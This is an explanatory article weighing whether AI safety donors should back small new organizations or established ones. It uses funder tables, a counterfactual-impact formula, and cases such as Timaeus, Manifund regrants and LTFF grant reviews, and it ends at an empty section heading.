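# Should AI safety donors fund small new organizations or established ones?

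## Who funds AI safety, and what counterfactual impact means

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. It covers technical research on how these systems behave and how to control them, policy work, and training people for both. Much of this work happens at nonprofits that depend on donations, and most of that money comes from a few very large funders. Other donors, whether they have $5,000 or $5 million to give, have to choose among recipients that may already have a rich backer.

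By a common rule of thumb, that donor should look for a small, new organization that the large funders have not picked up. The reasoning is that well-known groups will get their money anyway, while a few tens of thousands of dollars can decide whether a new project starts. Other donors would rather back an organization whose record they can examine, or give to a specialist fund and let its staff choose. They disagree about where to make the *marginal donation*, the next sum on top of what an organization already has or expects. The answer depends only partly on which organization does the best work overall.

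*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post for a public database of funding opportunities, gives the premise behind the rule. It argues that established funders suit larger grants, repeat grantees and projects already in their networks, and that a "massive long tail" of smaller and earlier work falls outside their reach. The database's developers are building it to fill that gap, so they have a reason to see the gap as large.

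### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the new name as part of a plan to work with more donors. Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Other donors accounted for about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

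The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by Manifund, a grants platform that is also one of the smaller funders. The average grant is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder, mainly Good Ventures' money | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | $1B |
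| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | – | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own | $60M | – | – | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | – | – | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | – | – | – | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Panels of recommenders advise Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $390,000 | $64M |
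| Lightcone Commons | New platform on which donors split grants | $0 | 0 | – | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | – | – | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization, a large-scale grantmaker only since 2026 | about $0 | – | – | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | – | – | $10M |
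| Manifund | Open platform with regrantors, who each grant from a budget on their own judgment | $6M | 144 projects | $41,000 | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Closed in August 2026; the Transformative AI Fund replaced it | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money appears in two rows, such as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Manifund's compilers doubt that the overlap changes the overall picture, but individual estimates can vary a lot. The mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 total at about $350 million by doubling a half-year rise from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition instead uses a $200 million target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

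Even Coefficient's figure depends on what is counted. The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports a total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024 and on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

Taken at face value, the rows sum to about $570 million for 2025, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient. For 2026 they sum to about $1.85 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic has gone public, so more money may come from the staff of AI companies. The funders are also less separate than the thirteen rows suggest. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round,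 so an organization that Coefficient has never backed may still get money from him.

### What the average grant shows and hides

Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about 43 times the sum that an average Manifund project received. Part of the reason is staff time. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year. At that pace a $30,000 grant is a thousandth of a year's output, or about two working hours. An application that takes a day to assess is expensive by that standard, however good it is. (Coefficient says it puts impact ahead of moving money, so this is a pressure on its staff and not a rule they follow.)

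The averages therefore give some support to the premise that small applicants have to look elsewhere, but little funding has been available elsewhere. Manifund and the LTFF together made up a little over 1% of the 2025 total. The LTFF used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, but it recorded 20 in 2025. In a $1 million round in 2026, grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, at about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91, which suggests that at least some projects they liked went unfunded, though it is little evidence about the quality of the other 490.

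The average grant is a poor guide to what a given funder will do. Coefficient Giving's grants run from $12,000 to $160 million, and a few very large ones pull the mean far above the typical grant. One $160 million grant in 2025 would have raised the average from $1.8 million to $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* grant list includes $37,000 to SecureBio for improving AI benchmarks and about $1.6 million to SeedAI for general support. The recipient's age and size can't be inferred from either amount. For AI governance work, the usual range in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* is $200,000 to $2 million a year, and a two-person startup could well ask for an amount in that range.

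The averages also don't show small grants made through an intermediary. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, which counts as a single grant. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000 and 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000. BlueDot has other donors, so not every dollar can be traced to Coefficient, but the largest funder does reach very small applicants indirectly. In September 2026 Coefficient also transferred its own program for people moving into the field to BlueDot.

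Average grant size also depends on what counts as a grant. Manifund's figure of 144 is a count of projects, and several people may fund the same one. *Where regrantors give* reports that Manifund's regranting program has paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, or about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project. The per-project average is closer to what an applicant would want to know.

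### Counterfactual impact, displacement and room for more funding

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives an organization $50,000. If nobody else would have given that sum, the impact is the extra work the organization does with it. If another funder would have given the same amount, the organization's budget is the same either way, and the gift instead leaves that funder with $50,000 to spend on its next choice. This is *displacement*, which forum posts often call "funging".

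Putting the two cases together gives the expected value of the gift:

**value = a × V + (1 − a) × W**

- *a* is the chance that the gift adds to the organization's budget.
- *V* is the value of what the organization does with the money.
- *W* is the value of what the displaced funder does instead, with the same amount.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose W is 1 per dollar. An established group has V = 2, but large funders watch it closely, so a is only 0.2. A gift to it is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. A new group does less with each dollar, so V = 1.3, but few other funders are looking at it, so a is 0.9. A gift to it is worth slightly more, at 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.27. If the donor instead regards displaced money as wasted, W is zero. The gifts are then worth 0.4 and 1.17, and the new group looks almost three times as good. How strongly the rule of thumb favors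 new groups therefore depends heavily on what the donor thinks large funders do with the money they save.

The formula is equivalent to W + a × (V − W), so a high *a* helps only when V is greater than W. If an organization has no other funders because its plan is weak, a gift to it will almost certainly be additional, but the donor would have done more good by displacing a competent funder.

Nobody can measure V and W directly in this field, but at least one guess at their ratio has been published. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), staff say they can typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If the displaced grant is Good Ventures' marginal one, V is 2 to 5 when W is set to 1. The estimate comes from an adviser looking for donors, and it predates the jump to $1 billion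 a year. It also covers only opportunities that Coefficient's staff selected, so it does not apply to an unfunded group that a donor finds alone.

Some of that advantage comes from cases where *a*, read as the share of the gift that ends up as new budget, can exceed 1. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. When a group is at that limit, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The organization gains two dollars and Good Ventures has one less to spend elsewhere, so the gift is worth 2V − W, which is the formula with *a* = 2. Groups in this position are mostly established ones with a large backer, which donors following the rule of thumb would avoid.

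*Room for more funding* is how much more money an organization could use well in a given period. It matters because V is the value of the next dollar, which may do much less than the average dollar so far. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it looks at how a group might use additional money as well as the cost-effectiveness of its existing work.

An organization with a large backer can still have room for more funding. MATS, a research fellowship that trains 100 people twice a year, described itself as well funded by Coefficient in its answer to the forum question *What would your organisation do with extra funding*. It still wanted to take 120 fellows instead of 100 in each of its two existing 2026 programs, at $40,800 per additional fellow. Those 40 extra places would cost about $1.6 million, not including a third program it also hoped to run. A donor could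 be fairly confident about what the money would buy but not know whether Coefficient would otherwise have paid for it.

Outsiders often cannot tell why a gap exists. When a commenter named five organizations, MATS among them, that could each absorb another $10 million, Muehlhauser replied with several reasons why groups that Coefficient rates highly may still be short of money:

- They are trying to diversify their funders. Here *a* is high, possibly above 1.
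- They could spend more usefully, but below Coefficient's bar. Here *a* is high too, but Coefficient's staff think V is lower than W.
- Their room for more funding is recent, or they are waiting in the queue for a renewal. The money may well come later, so the gift mostly buys time.

### Small, new and unfunded are different properties

Under the rule of thumb, donors look for an organization that is small, new and without a large funder, but these traits don't always go together. The research group Timaeus had all three. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that it got started in August 2023 on $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors, its first funding. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, was also small and new that summer, having launched in May with eight people. But it already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when Manifund's regrantors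 gave it $335,000, and Manifund calls that grant less exciting for this reason.

Being new doesn't prove that an organization will fail to attract large funders, and it is weaker evidence of that now than it was a few years ago. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. Coefficient is now looking for more founders through *Project Tailwind* (2026), with first-stage funding that starts at $200,000.

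Established organizations can also lose funding. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, has operated for about a decade. In its December 2025 fundraiser, it wrote that many of its past institutional funders had stopped or cut their support because of political or institutional constraints, not because they thought less of its work. Lightcone was asking for donations when it wrote this, but its account fits what Coefficient says about Good Ventures, which declines some opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, possibly including conservative groups working on AI policy. Other organizations may struggle to raise money because of the type of work they do. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots advocacy groups get far too little funding compared with the rest of the field. Gates, who founded such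 a group, does not attribute this to the groups' age or size.

Each property relates to a different part of the formula. An organization's small size affects how much difference a given sum makes to it, and its newness mostly makes V harder to estimate. Only the lack of a large funder is much evidence about *a*, and even then the donor needs to know the reason. If Good Ventures will not fund a whole category of work, a good organization in that category can have both a high *a* and a high V. If Coefficient's staff looked closely and declined on the merits, *a* may be just as high, but their decision is evidence that V is lower. If no large funder has evaluated the organization yet, the donor knows little about either term.

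## The case for small new organizations

Donors were already making this case in 2018, when several large funders had entered a field with few organizations to fund. While money is short, a donor compares good projects and picks the best. Once there is more money than good projects, the large funders can pay for every established group that meets their standards, and the remaining funding gaps are mostly at groups too small or new for those funders to have noticed.

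The argument only works when there is more money than good projects, and sometimes there isn't. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had more good applications than usual and fewer donations. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reports raising the minimum score for an application from 2.5 to 2.9, on a scale from −5 to 5. Donors then didn't need to search for overlooked groups, because the fund already had decent applications it couldn't afford.

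The condition holds better in 2026. Coefficient Giving says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its work, and it has been asking established grantees for bigger plans. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both groups evidently had room for much more funding, but the largest funder was providing it.

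### Whether the organization exists at all

The field's expected growth is another reason to fund early. If AI safety will be much larger in a few years, most of its work lies ahead, and the groups that exist when the people and money arrive will shape that work. A small grant now may determine whether a group exists by then.

The case for funding small new organizations usually rests on the history of two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, when few large donors cared about AI safety and small donors supplied much of its budget. Today's technical research builds little on the institute's early papers, except in decision theory. Its larger effect seems to have come through LessWrong and the people it persuaded to work on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, gave Nick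 Bostrom the academic standing he had when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Toby Ord was a researcher there when he and others started Giving What We Can, one of the organizations from which effective altruism grew. A funder who judged either institute by its research plan for the next year would have missed most of these effects.

Both are survivors, though, and the comparison leaves out any similar groups that donors funded in the same years and that then disappeared. Credit is also hard to assign, because Bostrom spent 14 years writing papers and giving talks before the book came out, and might have built the same reputation in another university post. The Future of Humanity Institute's first money came from James Martin and a foundation, so it is a weak example of what small donors can do. And if the value came from people and culture, a donor in 2005 would have struggled to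 predict it.

The argument applies to a particular grant only if the group would otherwise have folded or started much later. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an outside review of some early LTFF grants, includes a plausible case. The organizer of Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow, reported that $50,000 from the fund kept it open until 2020, after which it could support itself. But it was still unclear how much good this did, since the reviewer thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier.

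### Whether early money brings in later money

A first grant might also lead to much larger ones, because it gives a group time to produce results and shows other funders that somebody has looked at it. Timaeus is the main example in AI safety. Its first $143,000 paid for a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. SFF gave about $455,000 later that year, Coefficient gave $3.5 million in 2025, and in June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) explains that Manifund's regrantors were well placed to make the first grant because Evan Hubinger, the main funder, had mentored Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland and knew more about him than most donors could.

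Hoogland and Richardson, who works for Manifund, agree that the first grant let Timaeus start months earlier. Hoogland adds that because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work, and he is "pretty sure" that this helped to secure the later money. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got that money anyway.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the grant as an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. With the same return, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

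This number is very sensitive to the assumptions:

- Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and compute needs. With only the $108 million base, the return is 36-fold and the stake is worth about $5.2 million, roughly equal to the regranting budget.
- Manifund assumes that each year's donors buy the same share of the organization, but doesn't reduce the earlier donors' shares to make room for them. If each year's donors bought 20%, the three later rounds would cut the first donors' return by about half.
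- The "return" is money raised, which is a cost of doing research and not a measure of what the research achieves.

Better evidence on whether early grants attract later money comes from outside AI. The Fore, a British funder of small charities, compared 57 of its grantees with more than 1,100 charities of similar size, age, region and purpose. Most of its grants were about £30,000. The Fore's *Portfolio Performance Compared to Algorithmic Control Group* (2022) reports that the grantees' median income rose from about £128,000 in the year of the grant to £251,000 three years later, while the control group's fell from £133,000 to £120,000. Among the 50 grantees with enough data, the grants equaled 17% of the growth in income, so most of the new money came from elsewhere.

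This large difference may reflect The Fore's skill at spotting charities that are about to grow, since it picked its grantees from over 3,000 applications. The grantees' median income had already risen by 48% in the three years before the grant, against 32% for the control group. Four charities also account for almost 40% of the total growth, and income fell at ten of the 50. The Fore says the comparison can't prove that its support caused the change.

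Even if the effect is real, it may be worth less in AI safety. A local charity that finds new supporters may be raising money that would not otherwise have gone to charity, but an AI safety group's later money often comes from the same few funders, who would have spent it on other AI safety work. If a $50,000 grant leads those funders to give the new group $500,000, the grant is valuable only to the extent that the group uses that money better than whoever would otherwise have received it.

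### What large funders miss

By late 2024, people close to the large funders were saying that a funder with a huge budget and few staff could easily overlook single researchers, new organizations that needed less than $250,000, and requests that needed an answer within days. A small donor could act as an "angel donor", paying for a group's first few months and then referring it to a funder that could help it expand.

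In *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, Levin (2024) listed four kinds of work where individual donors could add something. Levin was on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team but wrote in a personal capacity, and said several senior colleagues disagreed.

- Work that would be less effective, or less independent, if a major funder paid for all or most of it.
- Work that major funders can't find, assess or fund quickly enough, such as events, individual projects and career changes.
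- Work with legal limits on the size of donations, such as political campaigns.
- Work in areas that major funders have decided not to fund.

Only the second of these has much to do with being small or new. One commenter added that hard-to-fund work includes terrible options as well as great ones, and worried about donors who mix socially with the people they fund. Levin agreed that donors should apply a strong penalty in such cases.

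In December 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, and that people who needed less would not get funded there. The fund was trying to fill this gap with smaller grants, and in the year to March 2023 it made 263, averaging $34,600. Linch (2023), one of its managers, said that early funding let people test their fit for the work and prepare to approach larger funders.

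That claim seems too strong for Open Philanthropy as a whole. A few weeks earlier, Matt Putz, who worked there, had written that his team, which funded training, events and media, made many grants below $100,000. The LTFF was also raising money when it described the gap. Linch had conceded in 2023 that any given project on the fund's list of highlights would quite probably have received money elsewhere in some form.

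The case Putz was commenting on shows that a large funder can miss a small project, and that a single post can be enough to fix this. In October 2024, Austin Chen's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* presented projects that had no large institutional backer and for which $5,000 would be meaningful. One was a survey of the year's AI safety research by Gavin Leech of Arb Research, who wanted between $8,000 and $17,000. Open Philanthropy learned of the survey from the post and gave it $5,000, as recorded in *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*.

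The survey had already raised about $10,000 by then, and it had been eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's open calls all along. Chen had known vaguely about the call but assumed that it was for requests above $100,000, that the form might take up to two days, and that an answer would take three months. Putz said all of this was too pessimistic for a project of this size. The project was good enough to be funded, but neither side had approached the other. According to Richardson's figures, the survey ended up with about $26,000, more than the $17,000 requested, and the surplus went toward the next year's edition. Chen's post mainly supplied information, which a donor can pass on without giving any money.

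Some of these 2024 descriptions are now out of date. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and it increasingly starts organizations itself. A new group that needs a quick decision is therefore less likely to be overlooked than before. But the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, and it's much less clear that two unknown researchers who need $40,000 would get a conversation.

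### Waiting for someone else to pay

A good project can also stay unfunded after several funders have noticed it. One reason is that funders who have never heard of a group treat its lack of other donors as a bad sign. If every funder does this, the group never gets its first grant, however good it is. One informed donor can break the deadlock by giving the others some evidence that the group is worth considering.

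The other reason funders wait is that they all like the project but each hopes someone else will pay. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". Chen recalls it happening among Manifund's regrantors with Timaeus and Apollo, which they all thought were obviously good. A first grant ends the wait here too, but if someone else would eventually have funded the project, it mostly gets the project funded sooner. That can still be worth a lot if, as Manifund argues, a few months could matter a great deal in AI safety.

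A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that when a large funder backs a project, part of its grant should repay whoever funded the project first. Small donors currently have a reason to avoid projects they expect Coefficient to like, and this change would give them a reason to fund those projects. SFF already has a version of this for its "speculation grants".

### How early grants have turned out

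Manifund has published two lists of its best early grants. Richardson chose three in 2025: Timaeus, the Arb survey and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The list in Manifund's 2026 fundraising post leaves out the survey and adds several other grants.

| Grant | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Published research on its agenda, then merged into Resolution |
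| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff |
| Arb's survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Came out in December 2024, to less attention than the 2023 edition |
| Robert Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom (separate grants) | $27,500 | Widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models |
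| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Became a standard test in research on removing such knowledge |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

Richardson also named three grants that had been a poor fit for regranting: $200,000 to Epoch AI, $250,000 to a writing platform at the Center for AI Safety, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group. Epoch already had large funders, and its proposal was confidential, so other donors couldn't learn much from the grant. Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor who made the second grant, runs the Center for AI Safety. SaferAI seemed to be growing faster than its leaders could manage. Chen stressed that these weren't necessarily bad grants, and that a group with a good record can sometimes make better use of additional money than a new group can.

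Hendrycks objected to his grant's inclusion and said that his earlier grant to WMDP, which had similar features, would be a fairer test. A year later, WMDP was on the list of hits. A large grant from one regrantor can therefore turn out well too, and it's hard to say how much of Manifund's success comes from backing small, unknown projects. Regrantors also don't always look for such projects. Of the roughly $2 million in the 2025 program, Manifund's records show $135,000 going to Lightcone and $115,000 to Apart Research, an existing training program.

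The table covers eight of the 201 projects that Manifund's regrantors have backed, and about 15% of the money. Manifund picked them after seeing how they turned out, and used the 2026 list to ask for donations. It argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of the program because giving depends on rare hits. A few hits could outweigh any number of harmless failures, but to judge the program, donors would need to know how much the hits were worth, how much of that would have happened anyway, and whether any of the other 193 projects did damage. The list alone shows that regrantors sometimes find good people early.

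The 2021 review of LTFF grantees comes closer to a full count. It covers 23 grants, worth about $804,000, made in late 2018 and early 2019, after the fund had moved away from established organizations toward more speculative projects.

| Outcome about two years later | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As expected | 5 | 18% |
| Weaker than hoped | 3 | 10% |
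| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Nearly half of the grants met or beat expectations, or about two-thirds of those the reviewer could judge. One person made these rough judgments from brief online searches, and left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. There is also no matching count for established organizations, so donors can't use these figures to judge which kind of recipient does better.

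Among small recipients, people who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seem to have done significantly better. Robert Miles was already making videos about AI safety when he received $39,000, and his average views per video then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Donors can look for such a record even when the organization is new.

### Independent bets

The argument that small donors can fund strategies a large funder wouldn't has become more prominent in 2026. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so the field should try several. When one funder supplies half or more of the money, its views determine which approaches get tried. Donors who pool their money or consult the same advisers may repeat that funder's choices. A donor with different views and less of a reputation to protect can fund a public campaign, a lobbying group or an unfashionable research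 agenda.

Manifund also argues that any grantmaker's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise. It claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. That could well be true of people with unusual knowledge of a field, but Manifund offers no comparison to test it.

The benefit depends on donors judging for themselves. Suppose each of five donors has a 50% chance of recognizing a good but unusual project. The chance that all five miss it is about 3% if they judge independently, but 50% if they all follow the same adviser.

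Independence also makes mistakes more likely. If each of the five funders has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. This is the "unilateralist's curse", which Linch lists among the things the LTFF tries to keep in mind. A failed research project usually wastes only the money and time spent on it, so independent bets make the most sense for research. A botched public campaign can damage other groups' standing with politicians, so other funders' reluctance to back one may be a useful warning.

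## The case for established organizations, and for delegating the choice

A donor who backs a new group has to predict what a few people will do, often from a written plan and a couple of conversations. With an established group, the donor can read its research, see who has used it and check whether earlier grants paid for what the group promised. When Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested places to donate in 2024, many were established groups, including Apollo Research, MATS and METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own.

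Some track records are stronger evidence than others. Coefficient Giving lists among its past successes Redwood Research's early work on safety measures that hold even if a model tries to get around them. Institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute now do this work too, which is fairly good evidence that it is useful, since they had little other reason to take it up. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. That is weaker evidence of what MATS adds, because it selects people who already want such jobs, and some of them would have got one anyway.

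In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), a guide for donors written after a round as an SFF recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz relied especially on track records when judging policy groups, because it is otherwise so hard to tell what works. Mowshowitz also thought that small groups with the right contacts often achieve a lot, while most think tanks are mostly a waste. A long list of publications is therefore weak evidence that a policy group is effective.

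A new team may also fall apart, or run out of money before anyone renews its first grant. This matters less if, as Manifund argues, a few successes can make up for many failures. The better argument for established groups is the time it takes to check new ones. In *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post for the grant-splitting platform of that name, Habryka (2026) suggests about 50 hours for a funder who wants to choose organizations directly in one of the platform's rounds. If the donor's time is worth $50 an hour, that is $2,500, which is half of a $5,000 gift but only 2.5% of a $100,000 one. Checking a single group takes less time, but a donor may have to look at several before finding one worth funding.

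### Why an established group can still have a gap

Donors who accept all this may still expect a well-known group to get its money anyway. In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving pointed to the good opportunities that Good Ventures declines, and gave three more reasons why outside money can still do a lot:

- Many groups need several funders, especially in policy. A right-of-center group benefits from funders who are recognizably right of center, and a group working on European policy from European ones.
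- Coefficient makes mistakes that others can correct. It was slow to act on its view that AI progress had raised the value of technical safety work, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work before Coefficient scaled up.
- The whole field gets little money. Philanthropy for climate change came to $9–15 billion in 2023, which Coefficient puts at about 20 times the 2024 figure for AI safety and security.

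For these reasons, Coefficient estimates that its suggestions are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The article gives no calculation for the range. The field's lack of money can't explain any of the advantage, because Good Ventures' marginal grants go to the same field. Coefficient offers this advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year.

The need for several funders is the reason that applies most directly to established groups. The size of the implicit match depends on the limit a group sets on one funder's share of its budget. If a funder has reached a limit of *s* and would give more, each dollar from other donors lets it add *s* / (1 − *s*) dollars. That is $1 when the limit is one-half and 50 cents when it is one-third.

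A matched donation can do more good than Good Ventures' own marginal grant because the limit has stopped Good Ventures from giving an excellent group as much as it would like, so the group's next dollar is still unusually valuable. The match alone doesn't make the donation better, since Good Ventures has to take its matching dollar from somewhere else. With a full match, a dollar to the group would have to do 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of Good Ventures' marginal grant for the gift to reach the bottom of Coefficient's range, and three times as much to reach the top.

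The donor also needs to know whether the limit applies to the group they're considering. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If that grant is most of Redwood's budget, as the description suggests, Coefficient evidently doesn't require others to fund half, and a dollar from another donor may not bring in any more money from Coefficient.

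Having several funders also protects a group less if one event would hurt them all. Chen suspects that much of Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. One commenter on Chen's questions would have given at least a 10% chance that AI companies' value or revenue would fall drastically within two years. A donor whose money comes from another industry could therefore give a group more security than another AI investor could.

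### What a missing grant means

Some donors treat the lack of a large grant as a warning. One AI safety researcher wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they would hesitate to fund a group that Open Philanthropy had passed over or dropped, unless they knew the reasons and disagreed with them, because Open Philanthropy's staff had probably thought harder about the question. That inference is strongest when the funder has dropped a group, since renewing a grant is usually easier than ending it. But a group may also have no grant because the funder never looked at it or can't support that kind of work.

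To see how much the reason matters, suppose that half of all groups are good and that a funder who looks closely backs 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones.

| What the donor knows | Chance that the group is good |
|---|---|
| The funder never looked, or is barred from the area | 50% |
| A new group has no grant, and the funder looks at a quarter of such groups | 46% |
| A well-known group has no grant, and the funder looks at 95% of such groups | 23% |
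| The funder looked and declined | 20% |

A missing grant is thus very weak evidence against an obscure group, but a serious warning about a well-known one unless something else explains it. For Lightcone Infrastructure, something else apparently did. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though its recommenders had found the group highly effective. (Mowshowitz's work appears on Lightcone's forum, LessWrong, and the post discloses this and other ties.)

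Donors can sometimes find out why a funder decided against a group by asking. According to one forum commenter, most funders will tell a donor they have heard of whether they turned a group down, and often why. A donor they don't know, with $5,000 to give, may not get an answer.

Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed 28 organizations in 2024, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Open Philanthropy's choices. Dickens was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy, and started from a rule of thumb against funding anything it had funded. Dickens wanted to support policy groups that openly put extinction risk first or worked against AI companies, and thought Open Philanthropy avoided them.

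A commenter objected that a funder's mistakes don't make everything it supports a bad choice. Dickens replied that Open Philanthropy's support was "weak to moderate evidence" that a group was following the wrong strategy, but that it hadn't affected the final ranking, because what a group does is better evidence than who funds it. One of Dickens's top five, Palisade Research, had just received a favorable grant recommendation from Open Philanthropy. So a funder's refusal should worry almost any donor if the reason was competence, but only donors who share the funder's strategy if the reason was strategy.

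### The 2021 argument about displacement

A donation may not be wasted even if the donor is sure that a large funder would otherwise have paid. Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, argued that small donors can do roughly as much good per dollar as large ones without doing any research. Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. If a small donor adds $1,000, either the center has $1,000 more, which does about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy, or Open Philanthropy gives the center $1,000 less and spends it on another grant of similar value. In the formula, V and W are then about equal, so the value of *a* hardly matters.

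Todd also thought small donors could sometimes do better than this by supporting people they know or funding the kinds of work that Levin listed three years later. But he warned that large funders have already considered and rejected many of the organizations that say they have funding gaps.

A "red-team" reply, written to attack Todd's argument as hard as possible, questioned what happens to the money a displaced funder saves. If Open Philanthropy spends a fixed sum each year, the saved $1,000 goes to its next choice. If it funds everything above a fixed standard, or everything good that its staff have time to assess, the $1,000 may go unspent. The reply argued that the last case was the most likely, because by Todd's own estimate the effective altruism community was giving away only about 1% of its available capital each year.

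Todd answered that large donors intend to spend most of their money eventually, so extra funds lower their standard a little over time, though this could take several years. Todd illustrated this with a toy model with three tiers of funding. The first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. Donors with $10 billion between them can fund all of the first tier and most of the second, so another $1 million from small donors also does 100 units per dollar. Another $10 billion would average only 19, because most of it would go to the third tier.

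The reply's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2021. Coefficient is limited more by staff time than by money, so a donor who saves it $50,000 this year probably doesn't enable another grant this year. Coefficient can spend the money later, since it is hiring grantmakers and raising its spending quickly, so W should be lower than the value of a good grant today, particularly for donors who think the next few years will be decisive. Todd's model also gives some reason for caution about 2026. A small donation hardly changes the marginal value of money, but a rough tripling of the field's funding in one year could lower it substantially, unless good new projects appear just as fast.

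Todd's other claim, that small donors can sometimes beat large ones, mostly held up in the exchange. The reply itself recommended funding individuals whose promise the donor can see but institutions can't, along with small or strange projects that a foundation would avoid. It looks doubtful, though, that a donor can match a large funder just by copying its grants.

### Rewarding groups for putting their best work at risk

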